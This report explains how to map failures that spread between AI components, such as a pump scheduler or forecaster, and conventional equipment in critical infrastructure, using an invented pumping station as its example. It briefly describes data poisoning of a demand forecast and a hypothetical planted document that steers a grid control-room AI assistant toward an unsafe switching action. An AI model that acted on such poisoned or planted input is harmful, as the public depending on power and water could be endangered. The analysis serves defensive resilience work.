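# Mapping cascades between AI and conventional components in critical infrastructure with fault trees, event trees and attack trees

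## Infrastructure, AI components and cascades

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose prolonged loss would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. *SoK* (Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian science agency CSIRO, counts a system as critical if its disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. According to Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, definitions vary by country but are largely similar, and they cover services and organisations as well as physical assets such as pipes and cables.

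Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls the physical equipment in these systems. It includes sensors, the programmed controllers that start motors and open valves, the protective relays that disconnect an overloaded power line, and the screens operators use to monitor the equipment. A fault in operational technology can cause physical damage, such as a burst water main, rather than just the data loss that may follow a fault in an office computer. Much of the equipment is old, and operators can rarely stop it for tests. Thapa and colleagues argue that research on AI security tends to assume these constraints don't apply.

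An AI component is a part of such a system whose output comes from a trained model. Examples are a demand forecaster, a scheduler, an automated vehicle driver and a language-model assistant. Every other part, from a pump to a programmed controller, is a conventional component. A model usually works alongside other components. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that includes at least one general-purpose model, and gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines a model with a content filter. By the same logic, a pumping station with a trained scheduler is an AI system, even though nearly all its parts are conventional.

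In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a trained forecasting model daily alongside its physics-based one. Electricity grid operators rely on weather forecasts to estimate demand and the output of wind and solar farms. By that year, Alphabet's company Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Language-model assistants are harder to count than these public uses, because an operator's inventory will not list tools that staff adopt without approval or documentation, for instance to troubleshoot equipment or write code. Thapa and colleagues call such tools "shadow AI".

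### Four kinds of dependency

Research on how failures spread between infrastructures is older than any of these uses. In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) cited the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's prolonged power crisis as evidence that problems in one infrastructure affect others, directly and indirectly. They sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds.

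A node is one component, service or human role, and a dependency is a link through which the state of one node affects another. An interdependency is a pair of dependencies that run in opposite directions between two nodes. An invented example is a water pumping station where a trained model schedules the pumps.

- A physical dependency carries goods or resources. The pumps need electricity from a substation.
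- A cyber dependency carries data. The scheduler needs readings of the water level in the tank, and the pump controller needs the schedule.
- A geographic dependency carries nothing at all. The pump controller and the network equipment stand in the same basement, so one burst pipe can drown both.
- A logical dependency is a link of any other sort, and in practice it usually runs through a human decision. The electricity supplier raises its daytime price, and a manager at the water company changes the scheduler's settings so that the pumps run at night.

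Logical dependencies began as a residual category, and analysts have mostly left them as one. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that the category has become a catch-all for "human factors" and that few assessments include it. This omission is a problem for anyone studying AI components. Logical dependencies include who may override the scheduler, how many sites one operator watches at night, and which manager approves a supplier's update, and any of these can determine whether a bad schedule reaches the pumps.

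Lewis and Petit call the 2001 classification the most widely used in homeland security. They may be biased, since they work at Argonne National Laboratory, which produced it. But readers can check the reason they give, which is that every element of the later taxonomies fits somewhere inside the 2001 one.

They also distinguish direct from indirect dependencies. A substation that supplies a pumping station is a first-order dependency of that station. If the substation needs a telephone line for its remote controls, the line is a second-order dependency of the pumping station, whose manager may well not know the line exists.

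### When two failures make a cascade

Rinaldi and his co-authors also distinguished three kinds of failure, which *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) defines as follows. In a cascading failure, a failure in one infrastructure causes at least one component of a second infrastructure to fail. In an escalating failure, two infrastructures fail for unrelated reasons, and one failure makes the other more severe or slows its repair. For example, a water main bursts while the mobile network is down, so the repair crew hears about it hours late. In a common-cause failure, two or more infrastructures fail together because of something they share.

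CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in an online glossary, gives two differing definitions. One, from a European research project, requires the disruption to spread from one infrastructure to another. The other, from Alberta's electricity system operator, is the uncontrolled successive loss of system elements, which includes a collapse within a single grid. Both situations matter here, because a bad pump schedule may harm only the station that runs it or may also affect a nearby hospital. A cascade is therefore best defined broadly, as a sequence in which the failure or disturbance of one node causes the failure or disturbance of another. The definition includes disturbance because a node can do damage while it is still running, as when a forecaster delivers wrong numbers on time every hour.

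Two sites can fail together without a cascade, because the same event can damage both. LibreTexts' *Infrastructure Interdependencies* points out that all the infrastructure on a flood plain may be vulnerable to the same flood. Suppose a substation and a water works stand on one flood plain, and the water works draws its power from somewhere else, so neither site depends on the other. The numbers that follow are invented.

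Over 10,000 days, the river floods on 100 days, and each flood knocks out both the substation and the water works. On the remaining 9,900 days, each site fails on about ten, for unrelated reasons. The substation is therefore down on about 110 days, and the water works is also down on 100 of those, or 91%, compared with 1.1% of all days. The floods cause these shared outages, but someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that the substation's failures cause the water works to fail.

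The dry days show that the works does not depend on power from the substation. If it did, it would also stop on most of the ten dry days when the substation fails, but in this example it almost never does. Timing is weaker evidence. A cause has to come before its effect, but a substation that stands a metre lower than the works will flood first every time, even if its failure does not stop the works. A record of the mechanism is better evidence, such as a log in which the pumps lose voltage and then stop.

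Whether the works failed through a cascade or a common cause determines where to spend money. A backup generator at the works would interrupt a cascade from the substation, but it would help in the flood only if both it and the pumps were on higher ground. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* notes that common-cause failures can also start cascades. In this example, the flood disables the substation and the works at the same time, and the loss of the substation then cuts power to a clinic on dry land.

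### What AI changes

In a review published in August 2026, Thapa and colleagues describe four changes in how failures spread when operators add frontier AI. They use "frontier AI" to mean large general-purpose systems, such as language models and the agents built on them.

One is coupling through software. The output of a trained model becomes the input of another system, so an error can travel along a path that no wiring diagram shows. In their example, an attacker poisons a demand forecast, the forecast leads to errors in dispatch (the choice of which power stations run), protective relays trip one after another, and several systems lose supply. They regard this as an old problem that AI intensifies and rearranges. That seems right, since a forecast passed to a dispatch system is an ordinary cyber dependency in the 2001 sense. Analysts usually check whether such a link is up or down, but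 an analyst who checks only that will miss the case in which the link works and the forecast is wrong.

AI components also change how fast failures spread. Failures that spread through physical links may take hours, which gives operators time to respond, while an error that passes between automated systems can spread as fast as those systems run. This contrast applies better to water systems, where a tank takes hours to empty, than to power grids, where relays disconnected lines in fractions of a second long before control rooms used trained models. In power grids, the newer concern is that automating slower decisions, such as dispatch, could remove the time a person used to have to check them.

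Of these changes, the use of shared models has the clearest mechanism. If several operators build on the same foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many uses) or take updates from the same supplier, one fault upstream can reach all of them at once. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) reach the same conclusion from the study of complex systems in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Because a foundation model is expensive to train and cheap to reuse, minor defects in it can turn up in many settings, and the resulting failures may be correlated.

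Thapa and colleagues classify this as propagation between systems, but in the terms above it is first of all a common-cause failure. Two water companies with no pipe, cable or contract between them could both run short on the same morning because both forecasters underestimate demand in the same heatwave. The closest match in the 2001 classification is the geographic kind, in which two parties exchange nothing but occupy the same place. Here the companies share a model or an update server instead of a physical location, so a map of the district would not show the connection.

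The last change is that protective systems can amplify the disturbances they exist to limit. An attacker may find inputs at which a small change flips the model's output from one action to another. Even without an attacker, several automated protection systems on one site can respond to each other's actions and reinforce a swing they should have damped. For example, two pressure controllers on the same main could each keep correcting for the other's last change, making the pressure swing wider each time.

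The evidence for all four is thin, as the review openly acknowledges. Thapa and colleagues screened 250 records, kept 226, and assigned each to one or more of five topics:

| Topic | Sources |
|---|---|
| New attack and defence capabilities | 157 |
| Compromise through data, models and suppliers | 65 |
| Loss of effective human control | 40 |
| Organisations' capacity to respond | 35 |
| Propagation between systems | 23 |

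The column adds up to 320 because a source can count under several topics. About 10% of the retained sources concern propagation, compared with 69% for capabilities.

These figures show what people have written about, and Thapa and colleagues warn against reading them as incident rates. They attribute the shortage to the difficulty of observing and validating cascades that involve AI and cross between sectors. Their search may also have contributed. Its keywords included "attack", "defense" and "supply chain" but not "cascade" or "interdependency", although they also followed up references and searched particular journals and conferences. The review's scope matters too, because it includes accidents only where they relate to security and focuses on general-purpose models. A small forecasting model trained on one utility's own records is therefore only marginally in scope.

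In their longest example, which is hypothetical, an attacker corrupts a document that an AI assistant in a grid control room consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it. Each step is plausible, but nobody has yet documented the whole sequence in a control room. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest. They are writing about a vastly larger kind of disaster, but the caution applies equally to a failure at a pumping station.

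Adding a link can also reduce risk. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* compares two ways of modelling a power grid and its attached communication network. In an abstract model, where failures spread according to the pattern of connections alone, having no coupling between the two networks is safest. In models that include the physics of the grid, more coupling makes the grid less vulnerable, except in an extreme case where communication failures take immediate effect. This is probably because communication lets operators see and correct problems. The same may hold for some AI components, so an analyst has to record what a link contributes when it works as well as what happens when it fails.

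### Three kinds of tree

Fault trees, event trees and attack trees help an analyst trace such sequences node by node. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 to study the Minuteman missile's launch control system. A fault tree works back from an unwanted event, such as the loss of a town's water supply, to the combinations of failures that would produce it.

Unlike a fault tree, an event tree works forward from a first failure, through the success or failure of each safeguard, to the possible outcomes. Event trees came into wide use through the nuclear risk studies of the 1970s, especially the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

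The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described attack trees in 1999. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into steps, some of which are alternatives and some of which must all succeed. Fault trees and event trees usually treat failures as random, with frequencies that an analyst can estimate. But an attacker chooses the step most likely to work and tries another if it fails, so analysts can predict little about an attack from the frequency of past breakdowns.

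## Listing components and dependencies

Fault trees, event trees and attack trees can include only the parts of a system that the analyst knows about. If the analyst doesn't know that an operator's override travels over the same mobile network as the pump schedule, they will treat the two as separate, and the station will look safer than it is. The work therefore begins with a dependency map, which lists nodes and the dependencies between them in a table or a drawing of boxes and arrows.

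Published research offers little help with this step. *Preliminary interdependency analysis* (Bloomfield, Popov and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of five years of work on power systems, which found that many studies analyse interdependencies without explaining how they were identified. The paper's own method has seven stages. In the first four, the analyst describes the infrastructures and a scenario, models the services they provide, adds the components inside each service, and looks for further dependencies such as shared parts. In the last three, the analyst turns the result into a simulation that runs many times with random failures. The analyst can return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a bad assumption.

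Bloomfield and colleagues intend the early stages to be light enough for small and medium-sized firms. The procedure below loosely follows those stages and adds a record of how quickly losing each dependency has an effect.

### The pumping station

Everything in this example is invented, including the times.

A pumping station lifts water into a tank that supplies one district of a town. The station's only AI component, the scheduler, runs in a data centre a few kilometres away. At six each morning, it sends the station a pump schedule for the next 24 hours over a mobile network. A local controller, which is a conventional component, checks the schedule against fixed limits and then runs the pumps. If no schedule arrives, or the check rejects it, the controller follows a fixed rule, refilling the tank whenever the level drops too low.

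An operator in the water company's control room can override the schedule or open a valve that lets in water from a neighbouring zone. Both commands travel over the same mobile link as the schedule. The station runs on grid electricity and has a backup generator. The data centre cools its computers with water from the district that the station supplies.

### Drawing the map

The analyst starts by naming the service to protect, defined by what customers receive. Here it is water at the district's taps. Defining it as keeping the pumps running would leave out the tank and the neighbouring zone's valve, both of which can supply the taps while the pumps are stopped.

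The analyst then sets the boundary, which determines what the study includes. Bloomfield and colleagues based theirs on an accident in which flooding at a telecommunications site near Rome cut communication between two control centres of the local power network. Their study covered the two power networks and three telecommunications networks involved. An operator with no accident to start from could instead include anything whose loss might affect water at the taps within two days. In the example, this rule includes the data centre but excludes the generator's fuel supplier if the generator holds three days of diesel.

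Next, the analyst lists the nodes inside the boundary and labels each as an AI component, a conventional component or a human role. Lewis and Petit combine existing documents with site visits, surveys and structured interviews. Their fieldwork in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017 took five months, although it covered whole regions rather than one pumping station. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which recommends an inventory of all AI components and of every other component that relies on them. By that standard, the pump controller belongs on the list even though it contains no trained model.

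The analyst can now draw each dependency as an arrow from the node that supplies something to the node that relies on it. Each arrow needs a label stating what is supplied and the time between its loss and the first effect.

| From | To | Content | Time to effect | Over the mobile link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Pumps and controller | Electricity | Seconds, unless the generator starts | No |
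| Generator | Pumps and controller | Electricity in a power cut | Seconds, in a power cut | No |
| Controller | Pumps | Start and stop commands | Minutes | No |
| Pumps, through the tank | District | Water | About 8 hours from a full tank | No |
| Tank sensor | Scheduler | Water level | Next schedule | Yes |
| Data centre | Scheduler | Computing | Next schedule | No |
| Scheduler | Controller | Daily schedule | Next 6 a.m. | Yes |
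| Controller | Operator | Alarms and tank level | When something goes wrong | Yes |
| Operator | Controller | Override | When someone needs it | Yes |
| Operator | Valve | Command to open | When someone needs it | Yes |
| Neighbouring zone, through the valve | District | Water | When the tank runs low | No |
| District | Data centre | Cooling water | About 1 hour | No |

The times change how serious a failure looks. If the scheduler crashes at seven in the morning and recovers overnight, nobody's supply changes, because the controller already has that day's schedule. If the power fails and the generator doesn't start, the pumps stop at once, but a full tank gives the operator about eight hours to open the valve. Bloomfield and colleagues say their method doesn't explicitly model this kind of storage, though they think it would be easy to add as a delay. Lewis and Petit use surveys to collect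 similar information about how much and how quickly a facility's operations decline after it loses a particular supply.

The content column matters because a working link can deliver a wrong schedule, which, unlike a missing one, may not trigger the fixed rule.

The last step is to mark what several nodes share. Bloomfield and colleagues list three reasons why services may depend on each other: one may use another's output, they may contain similar components, or they may share an environment. An arrow shows the first well. But two computers with the same software can catch the same virus without exchanging anything, so the analyst has to look for the other two separately. A simple way is to record each node's location, power source, network, software supplier and responsible person, then sort the list by each of these in turn. Any value that appears more than once is a possible common cause.

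In the example, sorting by network shows that five of the twelve dependencies use the mobile link. If the link fails, no new schedule arrives, and the operator cannot act as a backup for the scheduler because they can neither override the controller nor open the valve. At the next 6 a.m. the station falls back on the fixed rule. If the pumps also stop, nobody can remotely bring in water from the neighbouring zone. Sorting by location shows that the controller and the network equipment share a basement.

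For simplicity, the data centre and the mobile mast in this example draw electricity from different substations than the pumps. In a real district, the analyst would have to ask whether they share one. The map also contains a loop, because the data centre schedules the pumps and the district's water cools the data centre.

### How much detail to include

Dependencies multiply quickly. Lewis and Petit's sample table for a hypothetical facility lists 13 first-order dependencies, from an electricity substation to a seaport. If each had 13 of its own, there would be 169 at the second order and 2,197 at the third. Many would overlap, but a small team still could not investigate them all.

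Bloomfield and colleagues suggest starting with a coarse map and refining it only where answering the question requires more detail. In the simplest version, a service is either working or failed, and some parts of the map can stay that simple while others become more detailed. Their advice doesn't settle when to split a particular node, but a node needs splitting if its parts depend on different things or if another node relies on only some of those parts.

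The mobile link can stay as one box in the example, because everything it carries fails together. If the water company gave the operator a landline to the valve, the analyst would have to draw the two routes separately. The data centre and the scheduler already have separate boxes, because the data centre needs cooling water and the scheduler could run in another building.

The analyst can stop following a chain upstream when another step would no longer change which protections fail together, but this is hard to know in advance. In the Rome study, the level of detail affected the estimated risk of cascades, so a coarse map can be misleading as well as vague. A quick check is to refine one part of the map and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the other parts probably need refining too.

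Lewis and Petit describe four levels of assessment. At the first and simplest, infrastructure operators and emergency managers discuss the main assets and consult public sources. At the second, they collect information on first-order dependencies, which takes a few weeks if the organisations already share data. At the third, mapping second- and third-order dependencies can take a small research team months or years. The fourth and most ambitious level is meant to provide real-time warnings and often needs high-performance computing.

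This scale has a drawback for mapping AI components. It includes logical dependencies, such as who may override a scheduler, only at the third level, so a water company with a few weeks for the work would leave them out. The basic questions about these dependencies take little time to ask, and one conversation with the night operator may answer most of them. It makes sense to ask them at the start, whatever the level of the rest of the map.

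Their sample table also rates each dependency as low, medium or high in criticality. Bloomfield and colleagues show, however, that a component can be highly critical by one definition and unimportant by another. For example, it may rank high when judged by how often it fails and how much damage follows, but low when judged by how likely it is to take part in a large cascade. A rating is of little use unless the analyst records which definition it follows.

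### Dependencies that analysts tend to miss

A contract for an AI scheduler may name only the company that sold it. That company may rent its computers from a cloud provider and build on someone else's model. Bloomfield and colleagues already used a shared cloud provider as an example in 2017, since trouble at the provider would affect every service that runs on it.

CISA and its partners advise operators to ask suppliers where they host their models, and to request a software bill of materials, a list of the software parts inside a product. They also suggest asking whether the product can work without continuous access to the internet or the supplier's cloud. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that needs an internet connection, so a company can acquire this dependency without deciding to buy an AI system. If a supplier refuses to answer, the analyst should write "unknown"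 on the map, because a blank would look as if there were no dependency.

Even with complete answers, each operator learns only about its own suppliers. Finding a model that several water companies share requires comparing their maps, which a regulator or an industry association is better placed to do than any one company.

Unapproved AI use is harder to find because there is no contract. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian water, energy and communications operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 operators described unapproved use as common, while the remaining operator had blocked unapproved tools early. One interviewee guessed that close to 80 or 90% of staff were involved.

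Most of this use was ordinary office work in chat tools, such as drafting reports, looking up regulations and getting help with code. The interviewees knew of no unapproved AI agents and no use in safety-critical control. However, they were senior people describing what their coworkers did, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have missed some practices among frontline staff. Several interviewees also worried about personal devices that they could not monitor.

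A chat tool can affect the pumps through a person, so an analyst who looks only for network connections will miss it. For example, a technician might ask a public chatbot how to set the controller's upper limit and type in the answer. The map then needs an arrow from the chatbot to the technician and another from the technician to the controller. Training materials can create a slower version of the same path, and one interviewee reported that staff were generating them with unapproved tools.

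The analyst can start from the controller and work backwards, asking who wrote each setting, script and written procedure that affects it and how they checked their work. This is better than trying to list every tool employees use, because a full list would be impractical and people might hide their use if they expected punishment.

Several interviewees also said that suppliers were switching on AI features in products their organisations had already approved. An inventory can therefore become inaccurate without any purchase or breach of the rules, so software updates should prompt a review of the map.

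The utilities behind the AI are also easy to overlook. Someone drawing the pumping station would naturally include the pumps' electricity, but might draw the scheduler as a cloud with no inputs. The scheduler depends on a data centre that needs electricity, cooling and a telecommunications link, and the link's own equipment needs electricity too. CISA and its partners suggest questions for suppliers about hosting and internet access, but none about the data centre's power or cooling water. In the example, someone who asked those questions would learn where the model runs, but not that the data centre relies on the district's water.

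A useful list records which substation supplies each data centre and mast, how long its batteries last and what happens when its cooling stops. A large cloud provider may be unwilling to answer, or may move the scheduler between buildings, and the entry is then again "unknown".

### Who asks for these maps

The voluntary joint guidance from CISA and its partners comes close to recommending a dependency map, because it covers both AI components and whatever relies on them. It also advises operators to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system and how to return to conventional automation or manual control.

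European law creates duties for some of the same systems. *Recital 55* of the EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if their developers intend them as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The main duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by certain EU product safety laws.

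A pump scheduler may count as a safety component under the European Commission's draft guidelines. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent danger, or if its failure endangers health, safety or property even though it has another purpose. The scheduler's purpose is to run the pumps efficiently, so it could qualify only under the second test.

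Its result would depend on whether the controller's limits and fixed rule would keep the water supply running, which a dependency map can help to establish. But McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the infrastructure category as a "narrow gateway" with several conditions that a system must meet together. A water company would be unwise to assume either answer from the draft.

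In October 2023, a US presidential order gave the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the resulting 17 assessments in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). All 17 identified uses of AI, and 16 identified ways to reduce the risks. But only one included the likelihood of a problem, and none fully evaluated the level of risk, which combines likelihood with harm. Seven partly linked particular risks to the measures meant to reduce them, and the other ten did not link them at all.

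The agencies blamed the short deadline and a lack of data, and GAO added that the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security had been incomplete. The department had planned to fix the guidance by 31 March 2025, but by February 2026, according to GAO, the estimated date had moved to 31 March 2027.

The assessments that GAO reviewed covered whole sectors, and none of the six activities it checked was tracing what an AI component relies on or what relies on it. Even an assessment with a perfect score would therefore not have included a dependency map. A sector-wide assessment might show that water companies use AI to forecast demand, but only someone who knows a particular station could discover that its schedule and its override share a link.

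That person also needs the authority to keep the map up to date, and companies may not have decided who it should be. At a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives pass around. Participants also found that operators' resources differ widely. A small water company may therefore have to rely on its supplier for much of its map, even though the supplier is one of the nodes on it.

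Britain has a similar gap. *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, RAND Europe's description of a project with the UK AI Security Institute, reports limited visibility of where operators use AI and how dependent on it they have become. It also says that there is no widely adopted way to monitor how AI affects the resilience of infrastructure. The project aims to develop indicators of how much operators use AI, where it makes them fragile, and how well they have prepared for its failure. The researchers are studying energy and water in detail, with additional analysis of food and telecommunications.

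## Following a fault through components and communication channels

A dependency map shows that the scheduler's output reaches the pumps, but it doesn't show what the pumps do when that output is late or wrong. To find out, the analyst writes down what can arrive wrong at each node, what the node does with it, and what then leaves. Four failure modes are enough for the pumping station:

- **No output.** The 6 a.m. schedule never arrives.
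- **Late output.** The schedule arrives at nine.
- **Wrong but plausible output.** The schedule arrives on time and within the controller's limits, but it starts the pumps too late to keep the tank from emptying.
- **Output nobody asked for.** A second schedule arrives at midday and replaces the first.

### Rules for each node

The fault propagation and transformation calculus is a notation for recording how a component responds to faults. As Clerissi, Di Rocco and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supporting Early-Safety Analysis of IoT Systems by Exploiting Testing Techniques*, a component can do four things. It can propagate a fault, passing it on unchanged. It can transform a fault into one of another type. It can be a source, producing a fault although its inputs are fine, or a sink, where an incoming fault stops. Each rule has an input on the left and an output on the right:

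- tank reading missing → schedule wrong but plausible
- schedule missing → pump commands normal

The scheduler in this example reuses its last tank reading when a new one is missing, so it transforms the fault from a missing reading into an outdated one. The controller switches to its fixed rule, which makes it a sink, a component that stops the fault from spreading further.

Clerissi and colleagues use six failure types. The list above omits two of them, early output and obviously out-of-range values. Early output falls under unrequested output here, and the controller rejects an out-of-range schedule, which has the same effect as no schedule. The analysis of a node without a limit check would need to include out-of-range values as a separate type.

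Analysts also need a way to come up with faults to trace. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured brainstorm, first used in the chemical industry, in which a team of specialists applies a list of guide words to each part of a design. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives "too much", "too little" and "no" as examples. A team applying these words to the daily schedule might consider a schedule that overfills the tank, one that lets it run low, and one that never arrives. "Late" and "other than" are also common guide words, and "other than" might lead the team to ask what happens if the station receives another station's schedule.

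The table below gives rules for three nodes. Like the rest of the example, they are invented.

| Node | What arrives | What the node does | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | No tank reading, or a late one | Reuses the last reading | Wrong but plausible schedule |
| Scheduler | Wrong but plausible reading | Plans from it | Wrong but plausible schedule |
| Scheduler | Nothing wrong | Underestimates demand in a heatwave | Wrong but plausible schedule |
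| Scheduler | Nothing wrong | Restarts at midday and plans again | Schedule nobody asked for |
| Scheduler | No computing | Stops | No schedule |
| Controller | No schedule, or a late one | Follows the fixed rule until one arrives | Normal commands |
| Controller | Wrong but plausible schedule | Accepts it | Wrong but plausible commands |
| Controller | Schedule nobody asked for | Accepts it if it is within limits | Commands nobody asked for |
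| Operator | No alarm | Assumes the station is fine | No override |
| Operator | Late alarm | Responds late | Late override |
| Operator | Wrong but plausible tank level | Sees no problem, or doubts the reading and checks | No override, or a late one |
| Operator | False alarm | Opens the valve, or checks first | Command nobody asked for, or nothing wrong |

Four of the scheduler's five rows end in a schedule that arrives but shouldn't be followed. The controller handles a missing schedule well and a wrong one badly, so the station is best protected against the fault its AI component is least likely to pass on. Some of the operator's rows have two outcomes because people can respond differently to the same input. The notation represents this with several rules that share the same left-hand side.

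To trace a cascade, the analyst marks a fault on one arrow, applies the rules of the node it enters, and marks any resulting faults on the arrows leaving that node. The analyst repeats this until no new marks appear. The map has twelve arrows and four failure modes, so there are 48 possible marks and the process ends even if the map contains a loop.

When there is no rule for how a fault passes through a component, the safe choice is to assume the worst. *ArChes* (2021), which generates fault trees from the diagrams engineers use to program industrial controllers, does this for any type of block without a rule. Its rules for one block with two inputs also show a trade-off. The output is missing only if both inputs are missing, but an unwanted signal on either input is enough to cause an unwanted output. Similarly, if the water company gave the operator a second, independent way to open the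 valve, the valve would be less likely to stay shut in an emergency but more likely to open by mistake.

### Checking the rules by experiment

People who know a component well can still write the wrong rules for it. Clerissi and colleagues tested the irrigation unit of a farm watering system in a circuit simulator. They injected four types of failure (early, late, out of range, and wrong but in range) into its two inputs in all 16 combinations, ran each combination three times, and compared the outputs with those of a normal run.

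Early and late signals always passed through unchanged, but wrong voltages did not. A voltage near or below zero at the start of the signal made the unit switch on late, while one near or above five volts had no effect because the unit caps voltages at five. The engineers had expected all failures to pass through unchanged. The tests confirmed one of their five sample rules, but did not yet fully cover the failure types in three of the others.

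This was one simulated circuit with no trained model. The procedure should also work for the scheduler, and may matter more there, because a circuit diagram doesn't show how a trained model will respond to a frozen sensor. The analyst could replay a week of old data, freeze or delete some of the tank readings, and compare the resulting schedules with the originals. A good result would apply only to that week's conditions, so if the week had no heatwave, the analyst would still not know what the scheduler does with a frozen reading on a hot day.

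### Faults in the channel

Under the rules so far, whatever leaves one node arrives unchanged at the next. But a mobile network can lose, delay or alter messages, so the analyst should draw it as a node with its own rows in the table.

Railway engineers have a ready-made list of what can go wrong with a message. EN 50159, a standard from the European standards committee CENELEC, covers safety-related messages between pieces of signalling equipment. The draft of its new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2025), reduces many causes, from lightning to wire-tapping, to seven basic message errors. The international standard IEC 62280 has the same seven. CENELEC members finished voting on the final text of the new EN 50159, *Railway applications* (2026), in May 2026.

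| Message error | Example at the pumping station | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Yesterday's schedule arrives again | Sequence number |
| Deletion | The schedule never arrives | Sequence number, timeout |
| Insertion | An extra schedule, meant for another station, arrives | Sequence number, sender and receiver identifiers |
| Re-sequencing | A correction arrives before the schedule it corrects | Sequence number |
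| Corruption | Interference changes a start time from 02:00 to 12:00 | Safety code |
| Delay | The schedule arrives at nine | Time stamp, timeout |
| Masquerade | An attacker's schedule appears to come from the scheduler | Message authentication code |

A sequence number changes predictably from one message to the next, so the receiver can detect a missing or repeated message. A timeout makes the receiver react when no message has arrived by a set time. A safety code is extra data calculated from the message, and the two no longer match if interference changes the message's contents.

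These pairings largely follow the OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures*, part of the specification for an industrial communication protocol, which treats wrong addressing as an eighth error. Masquerade is the exception, because an attacker who knows how to calculate an ordinary safety code can attach a correct one to a false message. A message authentication code also depends on a key, which the attacker should not have. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026), which applies a draft European standard to wireless factory sensors, adds such a code at the first security level above plain safety and full encryption only at the highest. This order makes sense for a pump schedule because the schedule is hardly secret. CENELEC also notes that encryption alone does not protect a message against corruption.

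Defences against communication faults usually turn one fault into another. Under the OPC Foundation's rules, the receiver discards a faulty message and sends another request. If errors become too frequent, it stops passing on real values, substitutes preset safe ones and sets a warning flag. The controller then has no schedule instead of a corrupted one, which is an improvement only because it can fall back on a fixed rule.

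*On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) depends on a similar assumption. It rates attacks that only block or delay messages as having no safety impact, because the equipment enters a safe state, but rates the impact of forged messages with false sensor values as severe. That is reasonable for a factory machine that can stop, but a water supply has no equivalent safe state, since stopping the pumps for long enough causes the loss the analyst is trying to prevent.

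The standard also has gaps. The earlier edition, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2010), excludes measures to prevent overloading the transmission system. An overloaded channel can fail even when none of its messages are faulty, as when requests for remote help from Waymo's driverless taxis piled up during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

### When the message is sound and its content is wrong

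The seven defences establish that a schedule came from the scheduler, unaltered, on time and in order, but none of them checks whether the schedule is a good one. If the scheduler has underestimated demand, the network will still deliver the flawed schedule intact. CENELEC acknowledges this limit in the 2025 draft, warning that the standard does not protect against intentional or unintentional misuse by authorised sources.

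A channel fault can create this kind of mistake. Suppose the tank is full at 10 p.m., when the mobile link drops. The link recovers at 5.55 a.m., too late to carry the sensor's last reading before the new schedule. Night demand is low, but the tank is now half empty. The scheduler still has the 10 p.m. reading, and because a full tank lasts about eight hours, it leaves the pumps off until noon. The tank runs dry at about 10 a.m.

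The schedule has the right sequence number and valid codes. Its time stamp is 6 a.m., when the scheduler sent it, and nothing in the message shows that the underlying data are eight hours old. A schedule with no pumping before noon is also within the controller's limits. In the company's records, the incident might look like a bad decision by the model, and engineers could spend weeks retraining it even though it had processed the data it received normally.

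*Verification of Component Fault Trees Using Error Effect Simulations* (2021) lists a frozen image stream among the failure modes of a car's camera. The camera may keep sending the same image, so a check for missing images would not detect the fault, and the system may read an out-of-date speed limit.

One remedy is to time-stamp each reading when the sensor takes it and keep the stamp with the data. The scheduler could then withhold its schedule whenever the reading is more than an hour old, and the controller's fixed rule would take over. This would help because the station handles a missing schedule well but handles a schedule based on an old reading badly.

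Another remedy is to check the content against information the receiver has from another source. *Rule-based Anomaly Detection for Railway Signalling Networks* (2020) notes that trackside equipment will "slavishly obey" the signal box and cannot recognise a hazardous command. It proposes that neighbouring pieces of equipment exchange their states, so that each can compare a command with what the others are doing. Such a check would be easier for the pump controller, which already needs the tank level for its fixed rule. It could ignore any schedule that leaves the pumps off while the tank is nearly empty. The station in this example lacks such a check, and adding one would probably help the district more than protecting the message further.

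### A warning that never arrived

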